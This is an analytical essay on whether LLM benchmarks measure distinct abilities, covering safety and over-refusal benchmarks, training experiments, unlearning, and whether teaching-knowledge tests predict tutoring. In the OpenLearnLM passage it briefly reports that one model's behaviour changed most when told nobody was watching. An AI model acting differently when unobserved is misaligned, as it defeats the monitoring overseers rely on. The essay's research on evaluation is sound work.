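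The factor analysis by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues supports the single-tendency explanation. It placed three refusal benchmarks at one end of a factor and an over-refusal benchmark at the other. Two of the refusal benchmarks had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with the over-refusal benchmark. So the clearest separation found by Desai and colleagues may largely be one tendency measured from opposite ends, though probably not entirely, since neither study found correlations near −1.

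Safety benchmarks do measure more than one thing, though. In the same analysis, a single factor explained 47% of the variance and three factors explained 77%. A factor for truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with strictness in refusing (0.01). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the remaining factor "contextual harm", but it may reflect the scoring method, because the two benchmarks it links were the only ones of the eight scored by searching the reply for set phrases.

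### How much the format matters

Campbell and Fiske's matrix requires measuring each construct with each method, and existing benchmarks rarely fit that design. Desai and colleagues found two cases where they could approximate it.

For bias, several benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race. If gender bias is a construct, the gender scores from two benchmarks should agree better than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Instead, scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores from different benchmarks for the same group.

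The other comparison used benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted the strength of the correlation from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. The formats were multiple choice, written answers that had to match a key, and written answers judged by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, judged by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

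These numbers probably overstate the effect of format. In this set, a language model judged nearly all the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the coefficient for format could partly reflect the difference between declining a harmful request and solving a problem.

One refusal benchmark is an exception to this overlap. It uses multiple choice, and its results grouped with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with those of the other refusal benchmarks. This is better evidence of a format effect, although choosing between two options is also a different task from declining a request.

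Multiple-choice benchmarks and those with short written answers did not form clearly separate groups. The multiple-choice format alone may therefore explain little of the correlation between CDPK and SEND. Their shared examiners, translator and subject matter remain possible causes.

Unintended patterns can also appear within a single benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes an analysis of a part of bAbI that tests simple deduction. A typical question states several facts, such as that mice are afraid of wolves and that Winona is a mouse, and asks what one of the animals is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups that closely matched their answers, which should not happen if they measured only deduction. One group contained all the questions with the answer "sheep", another nearly all those with "wolf", and the third nearly all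 those with "mouse" or "cat". Some models may favour "wolf" because wolves are frightening. A preference for certain kinds of answer could also affect a teaching exam, for instance if examiners usually prefer the option that involves the pupils most actively.

### A bias benchmark that behaves like a reasoning test

A benchmark can also have the wrong label. To check for this, Desai and colleagues calculated a benchmark's average correlation with the benchmarks of a proposed new concept, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the others in its current concept. A positive result favours the new label. For example, a bias benchmark that correlates at 0.50 with reasoning benchmarks and at 0.35 with other bias benchmarks would get 0.15, which favours relabelling it as a reasoning benchmark. They estimated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole families of models,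 since models from one family tend to behave alike.

They applied the test to BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The passage doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". A model that answers "John" may hold a stereotype or may have reasoned badly. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers more often report its accuracy, which doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

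BBQ's accuracy score fitted reasoning better than bias by 0.15, with a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.23. This matters because OpenAI used BBQ as its only bias benchmark when it released GPT-5, and Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

BBQ also has questions whose answer is in the passage, so they test reading. Ren and colleagues had earlier found that scores on these questions correlated with general capability at 0.77, while scores on the ambiguous questions correlated at −0.37. The accuracy score that Desai and colleagues tested averages the two kinds, so the reading questions may account for much of its resemblance to a reasoning benchmark. If so, the ambiguous questions could still measure something closer to bias.

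The relabelling test sometimes favours a benchmark's own label over a capability. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, fitted its own label better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension by at least 0.52. But a second bias benchmark, based on predicting people's incomes, fitted knowledge better than bias by 0.14. This is weaker evidence than the BBQ result, because Desai and colleagues chose knowledge as the alternative label after seeing the same correlations. For BBQ, an earlier factor analysis of other data had already pointed to reasoning.

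### Two tests from one exam system

Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are broad and that many benchmark creators never define what they want to measure. Subject labels may also divide the questions in the wrong place. In the analysis of individual answers that covered bAbI, the four main dimensions of MMLU-Pro seemed to reflect the kind of thinking required, such as multi-step calculation, recall or judgement about a case. Questions within psychology or physics varied widely on these dimensions. The researchers revised descriptions of the dimensions suggested by a language model, so the exact names are uncertain. CDPK might also divide by kind of thinking, which would separate recall of Bowlby's theory from judgement about Soledad and the seeds, and it might have no dimension that corresponds to pedagogy.

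Another limit is the assumption that each benchmark measures one thing. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It is useful even though it combines five signs that need not correlate. A teaching test could likewise cover planning, assessment and child development because a teacher needs all three, even if they are separate abilities. In that case, a poor fit to a single trait would not be a flaw in the test.

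The main limitation here is that Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor. If general ability accounts for most of the differences between models, it can hide a smaller but real difference between knowledge and reasoning. They suggest subtracting the first principal component from each benchmark's scores and comparing what is left, which is similar to calculating the partial correlation between CDPK and SEND after adjusting for MMLU. Their results show that ordinary scores do not separate these abilities, but until someone does this analysis, the abilities could still differ.

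Much like the gender and race scores within BBQ, CDPK and SEND come from the same source, use the same format and differ in topic. In the bias comparison, such scores agreed closely even though they were supposed to measure different things. The parallel is imperfect because the teaching questions come from many exam papers and are probably more varied than BBQ's. We would still expect a high correlation between CDPK and SEND whether or not special education is a separate body of knowledge.

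CDPK and MMLU do not share examiners, but both use four lettered options. If a comparison showed that they ranked models differently, the format could not be the reason, but the habits of the Chilean examiners could. If they ranked models alike, CDPK would be like MedQA, a professional exam whose questions are plainly about medicine but whose scores seem to add little information beyond a general test's scores.

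## What training experiments add

Two kinds of knowledge may rise together across existing models only because developers add both at once. An experiment can separate the two by changing the training of a single model and testing it before and after. Suppose a developer trains a model on textbooks about special education, and its SEND score rises by ten points while its CDPK and MMLU scores stay the same. SEND then depends on something that the other two tests do not, even if the three scores are highly correlated across existing models.

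If all three scores rose, the result would be harder to interpret, because the textbooks might have taught general knowledge or the model might only have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. To find out, the developer could train a second copy of the model on the same amount of text about tax law, then test both copies on questions that neither had seen. Even a clear result would not show that SEND scores add information about today's models, which may differ very little in their knowledge of what the textbooks teach.

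### Giving every model the same practice

In the largest training experiments, researchers gave many models the same preparation and checked which differences remained. The idea comes from *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), which argues that some models do better on a benchmark because they have had more practice at similar tasks. A model can practise on thousands of exam questions without ever seeing the ones in the test, so this is not cheating. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune every model (train it a little further) on the same relevant examples before scoring it. After this adjustment, old and new models had the same relation between scale and accuracy on MMLU, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, so some of the apparent progress between generations of models came from practice.

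In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the team fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 practice examples and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions. They then gave each of the resulting 1,464 models (61 × 24) the real test.

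The team measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, up from about 76%. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

The scores also became closer to one-dimensional. The first principal component accounted for 70% of their variance before practice and 86% after, while the second component's share fell from 13% to 7%. Among the Qwen models alone, the first component's share rose from 74% to 93%.

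Two of the 24 benchmarks, MedMCQA and HeadQA, are medical exams. If medical knowledge were a separate dimension, their rankings of the models should agree with each other better than with rankings from other tests. The table shows how well MedMCQA's ranking agreed with four others.

| Agreement of MedMCQA with | Before practice (τ) | After practice (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| HeadQA (medicine) | 0.62 | 0.80 |
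| MathQA (mathematics) | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Before practice, agreement between the tests' rankings of models varied considerably, but this had little to do with whether the tests covered medicine. After practice, a model's rank on one medical exam predicted its rank in school arithmetic as well as it predicted its rank on the other medical exam.

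Mathematics came closer to being a separate dimension. After practice, agreement between its two benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84, while their average agreement with the other categories was 0.66 to 0.77. But MathQA agreed just as well with a test of common sense (0.85), so even mathematics is not clearly separate.

### What the single dimension measures

The first component after practice rises with the computing power used in a model's original training, which is unsurprising in a sample that runs from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Agreement was much lower among models of similar size. For models with seven to eight billion parameters, practice raised the average τ only from 0.19 to 0.28, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 64% of model pairs in the same order. Equal practice therefore does not make benchmarks interchangeable for someone choosing between similar models,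 just as CDPK is a poor guide to SEND in the middle third of its table. The remaining disagreement could come from specialised ability, incomplete practice or chance.

The results for one family, Pythia, suggest that practice does more than even out unequal preparation. The Pythia models differ in size but were all trained on the same text, so their preparation was already equal. Yet agreement between their benchmarks rose from only 0.25 before practice to 0.88 after it. A likely reason is that these small, old models were close to guessing on many benchmarks, and scores near the guessing rate rank models mostly by luck. Practice taught them to do the tasks, and the larger models then scored higher.

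Part of the overall rise from 0.52 to 0.76 may have the same cause. CDPK has less room for this kind of improvement, because only one model scored near the guessing rate and every prompt began with solved examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave models five solved examples instead of fine-tuning them, average agreement rose to 0.61, so examples in the prompt already provide some of the benefit of practice.

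### Is unequal preparation a nuisance or the thing to measure?

On one reading of these results, benchmarks rank models differently mostly because the models were unequally prepared for them. If CDPK ranked two models differently than MMLU did, the reason might be that one developer had used more exam questions in training. Zhang and colleagues support this reading with a separate check, measuring how well each model predicted text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. For base models (those not yet trained to follow instructions), this measure, taken before any practice, agreed at 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after practice. Practice therefore seems to have revealed an order that already existed. *Leaderboard Incentives* adds a theoretical argument for equal practice, proving that under mild conditions it leaves competing developers with a single stable outcome, in which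 the ranking follows the underlying quality of the models.

The other reading is that preparation is the specialised knowledge. A medical student differs from a history student mainly in preparation. If both took the same medical course, the difference in their medical knowledge would shrink, but that would not show that they started with equal knowledge. Thousands of practice questions on medicine can teach medical facts as well as the format of the exam, so we cannot tell from the models' convergence whether the difference that disappeared was in medical knowledge or in familiarity with the format.

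The choice between the readings also depends on the user. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data wants to know how good the model can become, which Zhang and colleagues call its potential, while a school that uses a model as it comes wants to know what it can do now. If one model has learned more about teaching because its developer chose better texts, the school benefits from that difference and would not want a test to remove it. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend equal practice alongside ordinary testing.

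### Practice that adds little knowledge

Training that teaches a model how to answer without teaching it the subject would help to decide between the two readings. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, March 2026) describes a method that comes close. It first trains a model on a single question with a known answer, which teaches the model the form of the task. The model then answers each benchmark question 32 times, and the training rewards the answers that match the model's own majority answer. The method uses no other known answers, so it can hardly teach the model facts it lacks.

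Wang and Heckel tested a group of open models on GSM8K and MathQA. Both benchmarks test mathematics, but answers to GSM8K are numbers and answers to MathQA are letters. The rank correlation between them rose from 0.58 to 0.91 after this kind of practice. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from the form of the task, and very little from differences in mathematical knowledge. The researchers also trained several of the models on half of another benchmark and tested them on the other half, to check that they were not just adapting to particular questions. Scores on the two halves were almost the same.

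They also compared models adapted for mathematics with the base models they came from. In published results, adapted versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had practised, the gap almost disappeared. A smaller Llama model gives a more extreme example:

| MATH500 score (%) | Published | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
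| Version adapted for mathematics | 50.0 | 46.3 |

The base model must already have had most of the mathematical ability needed to go from 0.6% to 40.5%, but failed to show it. It cannot have learned that much from one solved question and its own majority votes. The published scores come from other teams' tests, so differences in testing conditions may account for part of the increase.

Some models lost their advantage after practice, but the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from the outputs of a much stronger model, still scored higher than their base models. Special training can therefore add lasting ability, but a higher score alone does not show that it has.

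Familiarity with the task also affects scores in medicine. On a benchmark that involves making a diagnosis from a patient's records, practice raised the score of Gemma-3 1B, a small general model, from 21.9% to 42.3%, and that of MedGemma 4B, which Google had adapted for medicine, from 69.4% to 86%. A direct comparison between a medical model and a general one could therefore reflect which was more familiar with the format.

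A weakness of majority voting is that it rewards popular answers whether or not they are true. When Wang and Heckel left out the single solved question, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. On the SEND question about Rodrigo, a model that leaned towards "emotional" would probably become more certain of that answer. This weakness could be useful for comparing CDPK and SEND, because practice on real exam questions would teach models the examiners' conventions, whereas majority voting mostly could not. If models still differed after majority voting but became alike after practice on real exam questions, the difference would have been in knowledge or convention, not in how well they handle multiple-choice questions.

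### Models trained for one field

Developers have adapted many known general models to medicine. In 2024 Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared several of these medical models with their base models on medical questions, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. Most of the medical models did not consistently beat their base models. The general models may already have been trained on much of the same medical text, in which case further training had little to add. The comparison shows that this training did not increase medical knowledge much, but it does not show that medical knowledge is inseparable from general knowledge.

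*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) provides clearer evidence of selective change. The study used sentence-completion tests made from research papers in four fields, including economics and population biology. For example, a sentence about reinforcement learning breaks off after "the use of an Experience", and the next word should be "replay". The score depends on how high the model ranks the right word among all the words it could produce.

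Models trained on text from fields close to the tested one made consistently better predictions than models trained on text from more distant fields. If training had raised only general ability, the subject of the text would not have mattered. But sentence completion may depend more on knowing a field's vocabulary and phrasing than on understanding the field, so the effect on exam questions could be smaller.

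Sharma and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training generally lowered knowledge of the tested fields, by amounts that varied by field and model family. Two chatbots built from equally knowledgeable base models could therefore end up with different strengths and weaknesses across those fields.

The evidence for education is thinner. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *K-12EduBench*, tested 23 models on nine school subjects and found that models adapted for education tended to do better than general ones. But EduChat-R1-32B came sixth while the smaller EduChat-SFT-13B came last, and without each model's base for comparison we can't separate the effect of the training from that of size. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Pedagogy-R1*, trained a reasoning model for classroom use and built a benchmark that scores subject knowledge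 and pedagogy separately. That design could show whether training changes one without the other. (Training for dialogue involves a trade-off of its own, between supporting students and getting them to the right answer, as *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) describes.)

Singh and colleagues trained a model to raise its CDPK score, which could have provided a good test of whether the two benchmarks measure different things. They started from Qwen3-32B, which scored 83.4% in their own test. They ran it 30 times on every question in what they call the pedagogy dataset, removed the questions it always got right, and trained it on the remaining 440. This raised its score to 94.1%. Further training, partly on 1,050 examples that the model had generated itself, added 2.4 points.

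Singh and colleagues apparently trained the model on CDPK's own questions, and they tested it only on CDPK. They could have seen how far the training carried over by training the model on half of the CDPK questions and testing it on the other half, on SEND and on MMLU. If scores had risen on the unseen CDPK questions and on SEND but stayed the same on MMLU, that would have been good evidence that CDPK and SEND both measure a shared knowledge of teaching.

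### LearnLM and Gemini

The CDPK table has one pair that resembles a before-and-after test. It consists of LearnLM 1.5 Pro, which Google adapted from Gemini, and its nearest general relative, Gemini-1.5 Pro. The appendix tables of Lelièvre and colleagues also list three Claude models with and without extended reasoning. The Claude pairs show how the two scores respond to a general change, since extended reasoning is not training specific to teaching.

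| Comparison | Change on CDPK (points) | Change on SEND (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5 Pro to LearnLM 1.5 Pro | +3.5 (73.9 to 77.3) | −0.9 (72.3 to 71.4) |
| Claude-3.7 Sonnet, reasoning added | +8.7 (76.8 to 85.4) | +8.6 (70.5 to 79.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning added | +2.0 (84.8 to 86.8) | +0.9 (80.0 to 80.9) |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning added | +1.1 (86.3 to 87.4) | +2.7 (80.9 to 83.6) |

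Reasoning raised both scores in all three Claude models, and the model that gained most improved by almost the same amount on each test. We would expect this if CDPK and SEND both depend on a general ability to work through a problem.

LearnLM answered 31 more CDPK questions correctly than Gemini-1.5 Pro, but two fewer SEND questions. A selective change like this would suggest two separate bodies of knowledge. The two changes differ by 4.4 percentage points, but whether that is more than chance depends on how often the models disagree, which can be known only from question-by-question results. If exactly one of them was right on 15% of the questions in each test, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points for the change on CDPK, 5 for the change on SEND, and nearly 6 for the difference between the changes. In that case, LearnLM's gain on CDPK is probably real, but the contrast with SEND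 could easily be chance.

The pair has other limits. Google updated Gemini-1.5 Pro several times, so the version in the table may not be the one LearnLM came from. LearnLM's training may also have improved its general knowledge or its ability to follow instructions, and without MMLU scores for both models we can't tell whether its gain was specific to teaching. A dozen such pairs, with scores on a general benchmark for every model, would be much more informative.

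### Training a model to forget

The reverse experiment is to remove knowledge from a model. Researchers have done this mainly for safety, using a method called unlearning, which trains a model to lose one body of knowledge and keep the rest. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP reported that its unlearning method lowered scores on the biology and security questions almost to the guessing rate, while MMLU scores hardly changed. Across ordinary models, however, WMDP scores rise closely with general capability, so correlations alone would suggest that the benchmark measures little else.

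Separate knowledge should produce this pattern, but later work has weakened the evidence. Jakub Łucki and colleagues found that they could restore most of the lost performance with a little further training, even on unrelated material. The knowledge was evidently still in the model, and unlearning had mostly stopped the model from using it. A model that can recognise a topic can suppress its answers on it, even if it doesn't store that knowledge separately.

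Leaving the knowledge out from the start avoids this problem. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training text and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models did poorly on questions about that material but kept their other abilities, and they were much harder to teach the missing material than models that had gone through unlearning. This is stronger evidence that a specialised score can depend on specialised text, even when the score rises with general capability across released models.

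The same design would suit the teaching benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a practical way to find the relevant text. The method ranks a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trains a simple classifier to recognise the top tenth, and applies the classifier to the whole collection. Researchers could use this method to remove the documents most similar to SEND questions, then train one model on the remaining documents and another on the full collection. If the first model scored lower than the second on SEND but not on CDPK or MMLU, knowledge of special education would be separable from general knowledge of teaching.

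## Whether knowledge scores predict how well models tutor

A school that wants an AI tutor cares about CDPK scores mainly as a sign of how well a model would teach, so tutoring performance can serve as an outside criterion for the test. If CDPK measures knowledge that matters for teaching, models with higher scores should tutor better. But MMLU scores might predict tutoring just as well, so CDPK also needs incremental validity, meaning that CDPK and MMLU scores together predict tutoring better than MMLU scores alone.

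Suppose tutoring quality correlates with CDPK at $r_c$ and with MMLU at $r_m$, and the two tests correlate with each other at $r_{cm}$. Together, the two tests account for this share of the variance in tutoring quality:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_c^2 + r_m^2 - 2\,r_c\,r_m\,r_{cm}}{1-r_{cm}^2}$$

If $r_{cm}$ is 0.95 and both tests correlate with tutoring at 0.60, MMLU alone accounts for 36% of the variance in tutoring and the two together for 37%, so CDPK adds almost nothing. If CDPK correlates with tutoring at 0.65, the two together account for 43%. A difference of 0.05 between two correlations can therefore determine whether the specialised test is worth running, but most studies of AI tutors include ten models or fewer, which is too few to detect a difference that small.

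### How to score a tutor's reply

Tutoring has no answer key, so a benchmark needs some way to judge open-ended replies, and the most direct is to use human raters. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed human ratings of 2,444 replies to pupils' mistakes in 296 mathematics dialogues. The replies came from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven language models. A reply earned up to two points each for recognising the mistake, showing where it was, offering guidance and making clear what the pupil should do next.

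The experts did better than the novices. The larger models came close to the experts on average, while Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, did about as badly as the novices. We would expect this order if general ability made models better tutors, but the study has no knowledge scores to correlate with the ratings. Replies that pressed pupils to check their answer or explain their reasoning got higher ratings, and very polite replies got lower ones. The models generally pressed pupils less than the experts did and were more polite. A multiple-choice exam would hardly detect these conversational habits.

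Human ratings are also less consistent than they look. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback. Teachers and other practitioners checked replies against pass-or-fail criteria. They agreed on 89.8% of judgements, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.36. These figures could both be true if about 91% of the judgements were passes, because two raters who gave passes at random at that rate would agree 84% of the time. The practitioners judged that even the reference answers written by experts met only 80.9% of the criteria.

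Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied the criteria for the main results, and it matched the practitioners' majority vote on 92.3% of 326 criteria. Grading with a language model is cheap and repeatable, but the judge may favour certain styles or models from its own family. Edgell and colleagues have not yet fully checked for this bias, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first of nine models with 85.5%, only 1.4 points ahead of GPT 5.4. When they adjusted the scores for response length, GPT 5.4 fell from second place to fourth.

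L2-Bench tests whether models can apply principles of teaching but has no matching test of whether they know those principles, so it can't provide a correlation either. Its scores mostly rise with model size, but GPT 5.4 did worse than three smaller models in the role of conversation partner.

A third option is a reward model, a language model trained to score the quality of each reply. *MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) trained a small one on pairs of replies in which one was better. The better replies asked guiding questions or probed the pupil's understanding, while the worse ones often contained part of the solution. In the simplest version of such training, the chance that one reply is better than another depends on the difference between their scores, along the same curve as in item response theory. Training adjusts the scores until the better replies tend to score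 higher.

On 482 new pairs of replies, the reward model scored the expert tutor's reply higher than the novice's 84% of the time. General language models prompted to act as judges picked the expert's reply less than 70% of the time. But the novices tended to give the answer away, so a reward model could do well on this test by detecting little besides that.

One result suggests that the reward model scores replies mostly on their form. Llama-3.2 3B, a very small model, scored higher than GPT-4o for its replies to pupils when both were given the same simple prompt. But when a pupil had proposed a wrong answer, Llama-3.2 3B found the right one only 13% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o. A tutor that usually can't find the right answer would not help a pupil much, even if it asks good questions.

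### Solving problems and helping pupils solve them

MathTutorBench also tests how well eight models solve school arithmetic problems, so it allows a direct comparison. Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models that are better at mathematics tend to be worse at teaching it. Their tutoring score is the share of cases in which the reward model prefers a model's reply to a real teacher's. Calculated from their published results, the correlations between problem solving and this score are as follows:

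| Tutoring task | All eight models | Without Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Short dialogues, simple prompt | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| Short dialogues, detailed prompt | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Longer dialogues, simple prompt | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Longer dialogues, detailed prompt | 0.25 | 0.72 |

None of these figures shows a trade-off across models. The correlations are near zero largely because of Qwen2.5-Math 7B, a model trained to solve mathematics problems. It solved 88% of the problems, but the reward model preferred its replies to a teacher's in only about 6% of cases. Among the other seven models, better problem solvers tended to be better tutors. All these correlations are very uncertain. With eight models, the uncertainty range around the −0.06 runs from about −0.74 to 0.68, and even the 0.72 is compatible with a true correlation of zero.

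Models with unusual training are the most informative here, so it would be wrong to dismiss Qwen2.5-Math as an outlier. It shows that a model can be very good at solving problems and very bad at helping pupils with them. SocraticLM, a tutoring model built from Qwen2.5-Math, scored higher than Qwen2.5-Math on tutoring with the simple prompt (39%) but lower on problem solving (73%).

A second benchmark, which uses a different scoring method, gives similar results. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut off tutoring dialogues just before a tutor's turn and asked each model to continue. The instructions described the pupil and named the teaching principle the reply should follow, such as giving feedback or setting a challenge. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the model's reply with the tutor's original reply on several criteria.

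Models trained for mathematics again did badly as tutors. Qwen2.5-72B and its mathematics version solved about the same share of a set of follow-up problems (82% and 83%), but the mathematics version scored 31 out of 100 on tutoring, against 58 for Qwen2.5-72B. Shi and colleagues also trained a model, KMP-LM, on 150,000 tutoring dialogues, starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-Math 7B. It scored 37 on tutoring, against 24 for the standard chat version of the same model, and solved slightly more problems (77.5% against 76.1%), so a model can get better at tutoring without getting worse at mathematics. Practice may explain part of the tutoring gain, because the training dialogues came from nearly the same process as the test.

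Ten models in this study have scores for both tutoring and problem solving, and the two scores correlate at 0.39, with a range of about −0.33 to 0.82. The study also tested skills closer to teaching, including finding and correcting a pupil's error. Its data can therefore be used to test incremental validity on a small scale, by calculating whether scores on these more specialised skills predict tutoring once problem solving is held constant.

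| Score | Correlation with tutoring | Partial correlation, adjusted for problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Solving follow-up problems | 0.39 | |
| Finding the first error | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Finding, explaining and correcting the error | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Correcting the error | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Writing new follow-up problems | 0.19 | −0.06 |

The result for correcting errors is the best sign so far that a specialised test can add something to a general one. The partial correlation is 0.84, and even with only ten models, its plausible range of about 0.37 to 0.96 stays above zero. Leaving out the weakest tutor lowers the correlation only to 0.77.

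But that range is too narrow, because seven of the ten models belong to the Qwen2.5 family or come from it. Correcting an error was also the second step of a two-step conversation, so models that handle conversations badly may have lost points on both this task and the tutoring for a reason unrelated to teaching. And because correcting a pupil's work is a skill, we can't tell from this result whether a multiple-choice test of teaching knowledge would add anything.

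The correlations are higher in K-12EduBench, a benchmark of nine school subjects by Ye and colleagues. Across 23 models, the correlation between subject knowledge and problem solving ranged from 0.65 in physics to 0.88 in chemistry. But neither score measures teaching. The knowledge score is based on whether a model's answers are right, and the problem-solving score is based on a language model's rating of the steps that led to them.

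In the K-12EduBench task closest to teaching, a model reads an exam question and picks the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to creating something new. Claude-3.7 Sonnet ranked first of the 23 models on this task but eighteenth on subject knowledge, while DeepSeek-R1 ranked twenty-first on this task but fourth on subject knowledge. Knowing a subject is evidently different from recognising what kind of thinking a pupil needs to answer a question. But even the best model was off by an average of 0.81 levels on the six-level scale, so scores may also depend on the conventions of the people who set the answers.

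### The nearest test of CDPK and SEND

Problem solving tests content knowledge, and only one of these studies tests pedagogical knowledge separately. *OpenLearnLM Benchmark* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on knowledge, skills and attitude. Its pool of 1,386 questions on pedagogical knowledge includes all 1,143 questions from CDPK and SEND, and the rest come from a Korean source. In the skills part, models do tasks such as explaining a concept, diagnosing an error or advising an anxious student, and a language model grades their answers out of ten.

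| Model | Content knowledge (%) | Pedagogical knowledge (%) | Average skills score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3 | 86.1 | 8.82 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.4 | 87.1 | 8.67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8 | 84.6 | 8.63 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 8.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 86.5 | 86.1 | 8.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.4 | 89.6 | 8.40 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80.8 | 87.5 | 8.24 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on knowledge of teaching but second to last on skills. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest on content and highest on skills. Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest on attitudes such as admitting uncertainty, but its behaviour changed the most when told in the prompt that nobody was watching.

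Across the seven models, pedagogical knowledge correlates with skills at −0.29. The correlation is −0.35 for the group of skills that includes tutoring, and −0.14 for all skills after adjusting for content knowledge. Taken literally, a higher pedagogical knowledge score, which is mostly CDPK and SEND, goes with slightly worse teaching. Lee and colleagues find a correlation of −0.51 between skills and the average of the two knowledge scores, and conclude that knowledge and skills are largely independent.

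The data can't support a conclusion that strong. With seven models, the correlation of −0.29 has a range of about −0.86 to 0.61, so the true correlation could be clearly positive. The figure also depends heavily on DeepSeek V3.2, the only model with a low pedagogical knowledge score, and falls to −0.58 without it.

The other six models are within five points of one another on pedagogical knowledge. They answered only a test portion of the questions, probably about 285 on pedagogy. At 86% accuracy, the binomial formula gives each score a standard error of about 2.1 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point standard deviation of the six scores. The formula probably overstates the error, as it does for SEND, but the differences could still be mostly due to chance. The skills scores are also close together, with 0.58 points between the best model and the worst.

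Adjusting for content knowledge also controls poorly for general ability here, because 798 of the 918 content questions in the full set come from C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exams. Claude Opus 4.5 may have scored 66.3% because it knows less about the Chinese curriculum, not because it is less able in general. OpenLearnLM therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that CDPK predicts teaching, but it does show that a top score on CDPK doesn't guarantee a top score on a test of teaching skills.

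### A different ability or a different kind of score

These correlations are far below the 0.94 between CDPK and SEND, and below most correlations between ordinary benchmarks. This may be because teaching is a separate ability, or because tutoring scores contain more error or measure something other than good teaching.

Chance error explains little of the weak correlation in MathTutorBench. The reward model ranks many individual pairs incorrectly, but each tutoring score for short dialogues averages 1,150 replies. The standard error of each score is about 1.5 percentage points, while the standard deviation between models is 20 points. This gives a reliability above 0.99, so Spearman's correction would barely change the correlation of −0.06. Chance error also explains little in L2-Bench, where the standard errors are below one point. Raters often disagree about single replies, but this affects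 a score much less when it averages a thousand replies.

Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, however. If a judge scores questions higher than explanations in every dialogue, a model that asks questions will get a high score even if they are often the wrong questions. The human ratings that Abdulsalam and Aroyehun used gave half their points for recognising the mistake and showing where it was, which takes mathematical knowledge. The reward model in MathTutorBench learned to give lower scores to replies that contain part of the solution. A strong solver would tend to gain from the human ratings and could lose with the reward model for the same replies, so the correlation between knowledge and tutoring depends partly on the scoring rule.

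A model's tutoring score also depends on the prompt. A simple prompt told models to respond as an experienced and caring mathematics teacher, and a detailed one added instructions to nudge the pupil and ask guiding questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 50% with the simple prompt to 82% with the detailed one. The added instructions can't have taught it much about teaching, so it must already have had most of the ability but used it only when instructed to. Qwen2.5-Math stayed at about 7% even with the detailed prompt. A general model's low score may therefore reflect its default behavior, while a low score from a model trained only to solve problems may reflect an inability to tutor.

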